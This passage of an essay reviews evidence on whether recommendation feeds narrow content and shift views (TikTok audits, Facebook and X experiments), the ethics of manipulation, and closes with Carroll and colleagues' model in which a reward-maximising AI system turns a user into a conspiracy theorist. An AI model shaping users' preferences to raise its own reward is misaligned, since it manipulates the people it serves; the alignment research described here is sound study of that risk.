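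When simulated users chose at random from the recommendations, extreme items became more common. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead chose according to their tastes, they never consumed more extreme items than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue. Most users ignored those items, so the system learned to recommend them less.

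Suppose that extreme videos make up 20% of a list and that Ana is a quarter as likely to choose one as to choose anything else. They will make up about 6% of her choices, but 20% of the choices of a bot that picks at random. The system then trains on 6% in one case and 20% in the other. (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that tastes stay fixed, so their model gives a possible explanation of the paradox and can't rule out that recommendations change people.)

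TikTok audits often use bots that are unrealistic in a different way. Each bot watches every video on its assigned topic and skips the rest, so all of its engagement is on that topic even if the feed contains few such videos. Unlike a person, it has no other interests and never gets bored, so the system receives about the most one-sided evidence possible.

Bots are still useful because a researcher can hold their behaviour fixed while varying one thing. Any systematic difference in their recommendations is then due to the platform's response, whereas a change in a real person's feed could have started with the person. But bot studies can't measure how many people behave like the bots.

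Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much a feed changes when the user tries to get out of it. They used a language model to simulate the same 200 users twice, once with instructions to explore and once with instructions to rely on the recommendations, and compared the variety of the feeds. In one comparison, making the users more exploratory preserved more variety than switching to a different recommender. A feed that changes a lot when the user explores is less confining than one that stays the same, even if both are equally narrow for a passive user.

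### How quickly TikTok narrows, and how far

Much of the recent work is on TikTok because its feed depends heavily on how people watch videos. Older results warrant caution because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments and found that their results reproduced poorly and that the recommended videos had become significantly more diverse in three years.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran bots on the mobile app, which most people use but most earlier audits had not studied. Each bot searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching only those on its topic. Another set of accounts skipped every video.

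| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share of feed when skipping everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

The feed narrowed within 200 videos, and sports betting videos became about 30 times as common as in the comparison feed. But more than half of the videos were still about other topics, even though the account had shown interest only in sports betting.

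To test whether users could reverse this, the researchers copied an account by replaying its viewing history on new TikTok accounts. In an initial test with cooking, 30.5% of the next videos shown to copies that kept watching the topic were about cooking. The share was 16% for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for copies that marked each one "not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that in a new account.

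The "not interested" control works, at least for an account that uses it every time. But it is in a menu that users may not know about, and its effect can wear off. Some accounts skipped their topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. Compared with accounts that kept skipping, they received significantly more of it in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. This happened less often when accounts had used "not interested" instead of skipping.

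Pecher and colleagues followed accounts for longer, using TikTok's website. In September 2025, they gave 32 accounts an interest in cooking and in one of four contested topics (US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth conspiracy theory). For 15 days, the accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched either interest. Matching videos quickly reached about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking.

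Another 32 accounts began with only the contested topic, although they also watched cooking videos when any appeared. Over the 15 days, the eight climate change accounts saw a total of six videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the politics accounts 5,117. Flat-earth videos at first became more common in the flat-earth accounts' feeds, but cooking videos overtook them after about five days. This is close to the opposite of a rabbit hole, because the feeds moved away from the conspiracy theory while the accounts still showed an interest in it.

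In the politics feeds, by contrast, politics and cooking together soon made up 60 to 80% of what the accounts saw, and the balance between them stayed stable. Accounts that had watched only one political side continued to see mostly that side, again without a trend. These accounts were in a filter bubble, and in something like an echo chamber, but not in a rabbit hole. In January 2026, four further accounts watched both sides, and left-leaning videos rose from roughly 85% to 90% of the political videos they saw over nine days. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may explain part of this, and four accounts are too few to show much about TikTok's general leaning.

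The levelling-off is relevant to Premise 2, that the effect of recommendations compounds. These accounts gave TikTok extremely one-sided evidence for two weeks, and unrelated videos still made up at least a fifth of most of their feeds. Exploration and re-ranking probably limit the data loop. But a bot's interests can't change, so the experiment couldn't test whether the preference loop has a similar limit.

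### What real TikTok users see

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users. The researchers used a model that analyses images and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters, roughly equivalent to topics. On an average day, a person saw 332 videos, more than the 200 it took to narrow the feeds of Kaplan and colleagues' bots. Those videos covered 52.5 clusters, but about half of the person's watch time went to five of them. The feed was therefore much broader than what people chose to spend time on.

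About four of a user's top five clusters changed from one day to the next. Over six months, the median user spent only 21% of their time on their top five clusters. The share of time spent on each day's top five didn't grow, so by this measure users' viewing was concentrated but didn't become more concentrated.

Some of the difference between 50% and 21% is a statistical effect. If 332 videos fell at random across 100 equally common clusters, the day's five most common clusters would contain about 11% of the videos, although any five chosen in advance would average 5%. Picking a new top five each day therefore exaggerates both the daily concentration and the turnover. It doesn't affect the flat trend, which matters more for whether feeds narrow over time.

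Masood and colleagues also found that the videos people saw became less popular over the months, with average likes falling by about 617 a day. They interpret this as TikTok finding more specialised videos as it learns about each person. (Some of the fall may be because recent videos had less time to collect likes.) If their interpretation is right, a feed can stay equally varied while having less and less in common with other people's feeds. Pariser would then be right that personalisation separates people, but wrong that it narrows what each person sees.

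The donated records have no comparison group, so they can't show what these people would have watched on a different system. The donors were also volunteers, and 96% of them were under 35. In a separate part of the study, people rated browsing sessions slightly higher when the content differed more from what they usually saw. If other users feel the same way, narrowing recommendations indefinitely could reduce the engagement a system is designed to increase.

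### The average user and the heavily exposed minority

There is good evidence that TikTok's recommendations narrow quickly towards a topic when an account engages with little else. The claim that they narrow steadily over months is not well supported, and the donated histories are evidence against it for ordinary users. The Spotify experiment is good evidence that personalisation can reduce the variety of what each person listens to, at least compared with a list of popular podcasts. Facebook's algorithmic feed contained less from politically mixed sources than a chronological one. The case for a filter bubble is weakest for films, since the range of films narrowed less for MovieLens users who followed recommendations than for those who didn't.

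Most of these results are averages, which can hide large changes among a few people. Suppose one user in a hundred sees the share of extreme videos in their feed rise by 30 percentage points, and nobody else's feed changes. The average would rise by 0.3 points, which an experiment could easily miss.

The far-right group made up only 1.12% of histories in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample. The sample covered fairly heavy desktop viewers, so the figure may be lower across the whole platform. But YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, and even a tenth of that share would be about 280,000 people. The group's viewing was certainly concentrated, but the recommender probably wasn't the main cause, because blindly following it would have made their viewing more moderate. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point to studies in which people often reached extreme videos from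 other websites, and they expect that subscriptions also lead people to such videos.

The ranking can matter more for other minorities of users. In Kalimeris and colleagues' Facebook experiment, lowering the scores of videos with borderline nudity steadily reduced how many of them heavily exposed users saw. The usual ranking had therefore been causing at least some of their exposure, whether or not they had wanted it.

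The research is harder to apply to Lena, the teenager frightened by the disease clips. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that her feed would largely recover if she marked every disease clip "not interested". But she has done so only a few times, and she still finishes most of the clips. No audit has followed an account that sends such mixed signals, which may be common among people upset by what they can't stop watching.

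## Whether feeds change people's views and tastes

Audits with bots can show what a feed contains, but not whether it changes people's views or tastes. To test that, researchers give a random group of users a different feed, wait, and then ask everyone the same questions. Most of these experiments have asked Americans about politics.

Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a population past roughly 5% of the others. Many experiments also measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one, often with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

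### Turning the algorithm off

The three-month experiment with a chronological feed on Facebook around the 2020 US election also measured people's attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran it on Instagram too (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

The chronological feed changed what people did and saw. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user. The chronological group spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than those who kept the usual feed. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources became 69% more common and uncivil posts became 43% less common. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, polarisation over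 issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of political news by more than half. These users' political attitudes did not change significantly, but they ended up knowing less about the news, so the surveys could detect that effect of the feed.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber theory more directly. For three months around the same election, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts that people in the treatment group would see from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Among the 23,377 people in the study, such posts made up 54% of the feed in the control group and 36% in the treatment group. Posts from the opposing side filled less than half of the gap, and politically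 mixed sources filled the rest. People in the treatment group became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. They also examined 272 effects in subgroups such as liberals, conservatives and people with little digital experience, and none was significant.

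One likely reason is that political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people also get political information from television, friends and other websites. Another possibility is that Facebook had already changed people's views. Nyhan and colleagues warn that cutting like-minded content might not reduce polarisation as much as adding more would increase it. They tested only a cut because they thought adding more could do harm.

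Researchers also dispute what the chronological feed was compared with. During the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary algorithm to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

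Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same gap as the 69% increase, which uses the algorithmic feed as the baseline.) If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less, roughly half the reported gap. The true correction is probably smaller, because the fall overlapped with only about the last seven weeks of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

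Bagchi and colleagues' criticism limits what the null result implies, because the comparison group spent part of the experiment on an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. It doesn't overturn the result, since they did not measure attitudes. The problem is less serious for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, where both groups used the algorithmic feed and presumably received the emergency changes.

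### Turning it on

The Facebook and Instagram experiments could only take an algorithm away from people who already used it. If it had changed their views years earlier, three months without it might not change them back. On X, researchers could also test the effect of turning an algorithm on for people who had not been using one. This was possible because in 2023 X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

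Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They paid each person to use either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished it, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before it began and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

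Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed finished with more conservative views than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events.

| Outcome of switching the algorithm on | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
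|---|---|---|
| All policy and current-events questions | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |

The intervals exclude zero, but some only narrowly. The true effect on the combined index could be almost twice the estimate or only a third of it. About 15% of participants said they hadn't mostly kept to their assigned feed, which probably made the estimated effect slightly smaller.

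Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely. This estimate comes from three times as many people as the one for switching the algorithm on, and it is more precise. Switching in either direction changed partisanship and affective polarisation by no more than 0.01 standard deviations.

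The averages for all four groups make the asymmetry easier to see:

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
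| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Only the people who had never left the chronological feed gave different answers from the rest. After seven weeks with the algorithm, new users answered much like people who had been using it all along.

### Why turning it off might not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues think that the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm cut the share of posts from news outlets from 27% to 11%, and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%. (Liberal posts were still about twice as common, at 33%, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.)

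People who switched to the algorithmic feed then followed more conservative activists, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32). Those follows also change the chronological feed. If these users had switched back to it, posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% more common in their feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on it throughout.

Suppose Ana starts using the algorithmic feed, sees a post from an entertaining activist and follows him. When she turns the algorithm off a month later, she still sees his posts. An experiment that began on the day she turned it off would find no effect on her views, because the algorithm had already helped choose her sources.

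*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports one step in this explanation, that following someone can change one's mind. In this field experiment, researchers used paid quizzes to get young American adults to follow video creators matched to their interests. The policy views of people who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left. A comparison group followed creators whose videos were almost entirely non-political, which helps separate the effect of the politics from the effect of spending more time on social media.

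Still, nobody in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment switched the algorithm both on and off, so the claim that the effect persists comes from comparing people who turned it on with different people who turned it off. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for seven weeks, then off, and survey the same people again months later. Following conservative accounts might also be a result of changed views rather than their cause, since someone who has become more conservative has a reason to follow such accounts.

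Another difficulty is that people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, while the algorithm was X's default. They were somewhat more educated, more often white and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics and found the same asymmetry. But people who turn off an algorithm may also differ in ways the surveys didn't record, such as wanting more control over what they read. Random assignment makes 0.12 a fair estimate for these 1,206 people, but it may be too high or too low for everyone else.

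The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to measure this difference well, but the difference fits the idea that people are more easily persuaded of things they were already inclined to believe.

Ranking posts by engagement could have changed people's views even if X didn't intend it and no training objective rewarded it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted engaging political posts, which at that time happened to be more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. The experiment can't confirm his explanation, because the researchers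 couldn't see why each post was ranked where it was.

### Changing how hostile the feed is

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it increased untrustworthy content but reduced incivility. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the algorithm and moving only one kind of post up or down the feed.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked each post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of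 the average feed.

After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others' for a week. Each group had its own control group, whose feed order was unchanged. People rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the thermometer (interval 0.2 to 4.1) when hostile posts became rarer, and 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8) when they became more common. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

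The effect here was about the same size in both directions, unlike in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Removing content from a feed can therefore change attitudes, at least briefly. It is unclear how long the change lasts, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but this effect did not show up in the final survey.

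A much longer experiment found something similar. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking. One promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

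Averaged over all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

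This effect is very small, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a study with ten main outcomes. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect.

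### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested, over a short period, the worry that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people. They recruited almost 9,000 people for four experiments on a website that imitated YouTube. In three of these, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got lists with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that disagreed.

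Participants' opinions mostly did not depend on which lists they got. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which slanted lists made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates whose opening video was conservative by 0.05, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The experiment changed what people watched only a little. Liberals who got slanted lists chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who got balanced lists, and the corresponding difference for conservatives was 12 points. Over four choices, each difference amounts to less than half a video per person, so a large effect on anyone's view of gun control would be surprising.

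The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole theory with a stronger treatment. The researchers gave people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity made no detectable difference. For moderates, it did matter whether the videos were liberal or conservative.

These results are evidence against the idea that a recommender can radicalise ordinary viewers in one sitting, but they are only weak evidence against slower effects, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendation lists depended on the video a person had just watched, not on a longer viewing history. The study also couldn't have detected an effect confined to a few very susceptible people.

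### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content, Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but no more polarised |
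| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | More constructive posts or news, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted videos, imitation YouTube | 23 minutes | Mostly none |

Whether an experiment turned the algorithm on or off explains part of the pattern. Experiments that turned it off on three platforms found no detectable effect on attitudes, while the only experiment that turned one on found an effect. We would expect these results if algorithms affect attitudes mostly early on, by influencing whom people follow. But nobody has turned on Facebook's algorithm for people who had been using Facebook without it, so this explanation relies heavily on evidence from X.

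X also shows more political content than Facebook, which would make its feed more influential. About half of the posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. The same proportional change in political content therefore amounts to far more posts on X.

Researchers also measured different things. Suppose an algorithm moves everybody slightly to the right. Conservatives end up further from the centre and liberals end up closer to it, so average polarisation may not change at all. An experiment that measured only polarisation would miss this shift, which questions about inflation or Ukraine could detect. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the different results, because Nyhan and colleagues looked at liberals and conservatives separately and still found no effect.

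People's feelings about the parties seem hard to move unless a change to the feed targets those feelings. The two experiments that succeeded changed how much hostile or constructive content people saw, and their effects were still small. An effect as small as Stray and colleagues' could have gone unnoticed in the X experiment that turned the algorithm on.

The length of an experiment does little to explain whether it found an effect. An effect appeared after a week in one experiment but not after three months in others. All of these periods are short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms.

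There is good evidence for a modest version of Premise 1. At least one widely used recommender, as its owner ran it, changed some people's political opinions and priorities, not only what they saw. The evidence comes from a single experiment on active users of one platform during one summer, so it is a poor guide to how large such effects are elsewhere.

### Music, films and shopping

There is much less evidence on tastes. The Spotify experiment with personalised podcast recommendations measured what people played, which can change with what is on the screen even if their tastes don't. The laboratory experiments with made-up ratings measured opinions and prices shortly after participants saw the ratings, so they don't show a lasting change of taste either.

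Gauthier and colleagues' data offer a small hint that the effect of extra exposure on whom people follow depends on the type of account. Posts from entertainment accounts made up 42% of the chronological feed and 52% of the algorithmic one, a larger rise than for conservative activists. Yet seven weeks of this extra entertainment had no visible effect on the share of entertainment accounts that people followed after switching to the algorithm, while the small increase in posts from conservative activists did affect whom they followed.

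It is only a hint, because "entertainment" includes both football and film stars. Someone who switched from following comedians to horror directors would look unchanged. People also watch many things without following whoever made them.

So it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 0.12 to Marek's taste in jazz. Tastes might be easier to change than political views, since few people have spent years defending their favourite podcasts, or harder, because nobody can argue a listener into enjoying a piece of music. These are guesses, and the experiments on politics can't settle which is right.

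### Whether the change feeds on itself

Premise 2 requires that recommendations change people, that people's changed behaviour alters later recommendations, and that those recommendations change people further. None of these experiments tested the whole process.

Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy and current events only at the end of the seven weeks, so their data can't show whether the shift in views would keep growing. Views could have moved by 0.12 standard deviations in the first week and then stopped, in which case the shift after a year would still be 0.12. If they moved at a steady rate and kept going, the shift after a year would be about 0.9, which is very large. If each week's change made the next one larger, it would be greater still.

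Two comparisons suggest that the effect levels off. People who were already using X's algorithm before the experiment weren't much more conservative than those who had used it for seven weeks, though they should have been if views kept moving at the same rate. The effect that Stray and colleagues measured after months was also no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues measured after a week. Both are weak evidence, because the first comparison is between people who had chosen different feeds and the second is between different interventions.

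The X experiment recorded one cycle of a small feedback loop. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and users followed some of those activists, which added more conservative posts to their chronological feeds. The researchers didn't observe whether those posts led users to follow more accounts, so we don't know how strongly the loop reinforces itself.

These experiments don't show what happens when a model retrains on preferences it has changed. Both groups in the X experiment used a platform with the same model behind it. That model learns from all the platform's users, so even if a few thousand participants' new opinions changed what they clicked on, this would have almost no effect on it. On Liu and colleagues' imitation YouTube, each choice affected the next list of videos, but the researchers had collected the recommendations from YouTube beforehand, and no model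 retrained on what participants chose.

Changed attitudes might reach the training data if enough people changed. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising posts. They also expect that creators would adjust what they make if a new ranking applied to everybody. Such a loop could amplify improvements as well as harms.

Changing the feed for everyone could also have effects that surveys of individuals don't measure. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed for an entire online debate. In the model, people's engagement fell but spread more evenly over the accounts they already followed, and the debate became less segregated. That can happen even if, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, no individual feels any warmer towards the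 other party. The result describes who engages with whom, and doesn't show whether a recommender retrained on that engagement would change anyone's views further.

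## When shaping a preference is wrong

X's algorithm shifted some people's political opinions, but newspapers, colleagues and spouses do that too. A teacher who gets pupils to enjoy poetry also changes what they want, and few parents would object. Premise 4 of the argument for acting early, that some of the changes are bad, therefore needs a standard that separates objectionable influence from ordinary influence.

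Any such standard should give sensible results in three cases. Marek's music app led him to jazz, which he now loves. Ana's feed shifted from restaurant feuds to clips about landlords. A year ago rents bored her, but now she is furious about them, campaigns for tenants and opens the app twice as often. When Owen moved to a city where he knew nobody, he badly wanted friends. His app kept showing him videos about cosy evenings alone, and now he turns down invitations and is content. Suppose none of these changes would have happened without the apps.

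### Four tests for manipulation

Philosophers usually discuss objectionable influence as manipulation, which they distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main definitions and the counterexamples to each.

One influential definition of manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Marek, Ana and Owen can't see why their apps chose what they chose, so all three would count as manipulated, along with nearly everyone else who uses a ranked feed. If Ana's app displayed a banner explaining that it shows her these clips because angry people stay longer, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it might work almost as well. Guilt trips and nagging can also work even though the target usually knows what is going on.

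*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. Covertness is also hard to measure. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning is too narrow if taken literally. Subliminal advertising would count if it worked as well as people imagine, but a guilt trip wouldn't, because the guilty person still deliberates. Widening the definition to any influence that isn't rational makes it far too broad, since it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. It would also include Marek, because he came to love jazz by hearing forty tracks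 and not by considering an argument. Yet it might not include Ana if her clips contained accurate figures and sound reasoning, even if the app picked them only because furious people keep watching.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a narrower version, which depends on whether the influence leaves someone with a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or misdirected attention. Marek has made no such mistake, and Owen may have no false beliefs. Ana has made one if her anger is out of proportion to what landlords have done, but somebody has to decide how angry a tenant should be, and few people would trust a platform or a government with that decision.

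Many people object to feeds that maximise engagement because they seem to serve the company at the user's expense. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, similarly says that manipulation is wrong because it displaces the user's reflective interests with the objectives of the system or its designer. The company's profit can't be the whole problem, because Marek's music service also gains from his new habit. It is harder to work out whether the user has lost. Ana sleeps badly but has found a cause and several friends. Owen has lost a chance of friendship that he no longer wants. He is worse off if friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, and probably better off if contentment is what matters.

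This test also permits bad methods that happen to help. Suppose Owen's app had shown him clips about people who die alone until he was frightened enough to join a choir, and he had loved the choir. He would have benefited, but many people would still object to what the app did.

(If manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, software may be incapable of it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at what the designers intended, or at whether they could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law.)

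Under the remaining test, an influence is wrong if the person would reject it on reflection. The test draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. *Recommended Selves* gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her desire to go to work is strong enough to get her there every day, but she doesn't endorse it and would rather be a painter. Lena, the teenager who finishes disease clips she hates, is in a similar position. Her feed fails the test, as it should, and Marek's passes. But Owen's answer depends on when someone asks him. A year ago, the prospect of not wanting friends would have horrified him, and now he would say he is lucky.

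Even at a single moment, it is unclear what reflection involves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) examines Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. A nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. But people disagree about what is irrational. Someone who cares much less about old age than about the present may prefer to put £140 a month into a pension instead of £200. If caring less about old age is irrational, an idealised version of the person would welcome a nudge towards £200, but if it is only a preference, they might resent it.

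Hausman argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that there may be no true preference left after removing people's errors, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

### Whose preferences should judge the change

Owen's case suggests letting the earlier self decide, because the app had not yet influenced it. But this would let people's current tastes permanently keep them from developing better ones. Marek had no interest in jazz and might have said he didn't want to acquire one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. Another feed may also have shaped the earlier self.

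The later self has the advantage of knowing what the new life is like, but its approval may be worthless if the influence produced that approval too. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a man into adopting a child although he would prefer to remain child-free. He comes to love the child and is glad he was nudged, so the nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. Yet the government has pushed him towards something he didn't want, knowing that he would come to want it. If the later self's approval is the standard, any influence that changes people thoroughly enough will be acceptable.

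One reply is to trust the later self only if the change came about in the right way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Ana's new opinion about rents would deserve more weight if she had read widely before forming it. But this reply requires a test for legitimate influence, and the later self's judgment was supposed to provide that test.

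Asking both selves doesn't solve the problem either, as Pettigrew argues. Suppose Owen is considering a job at a remote lighthouse, and rates that life 6 out of 10 and life in the city 5. If he goes, he will sink into gloom and rate the lighthouse 2 and the city 1. If he stays, he will come to rate the city 9. He would choose the lighthouse both before and after going, although he would have been far happier in the city. (This assumes that his ratings at different times are comparable, which is itself controversial.)

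There may also be no single answer. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that when a choice transforms people, they might be happy with whichever option they chose. Owen might be equally glad to have become a hermit or the life of the party.

A third possible judge is the person Owen would have become without the app, a baseline researchers have tried to compute. This excludes the app's influence but not other influences. Without the app, Ana might have spent the year absorbing her brother-in-law's opinions about landlords. Under this standard, a system also gets no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway, which is the purpose of a therapy app.

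### Eight objectives for an AI system

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses the choice of judge mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step.

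Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, replaces the single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a can change both the world's state s and the person's state θ, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each version of the person can score any step, including steps taken when the person was in a different state of mind.

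In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to normal. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories for ten steps scores −1,000 by his present preferences and 1,000 by those he has once converted. If each step is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 for the first step plus 900 for the other nine, or 800. Doing nothing would score only 100. An ordinary recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement is closest to this step-by-step scoring.

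Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system converts Bob because the later scores are high |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
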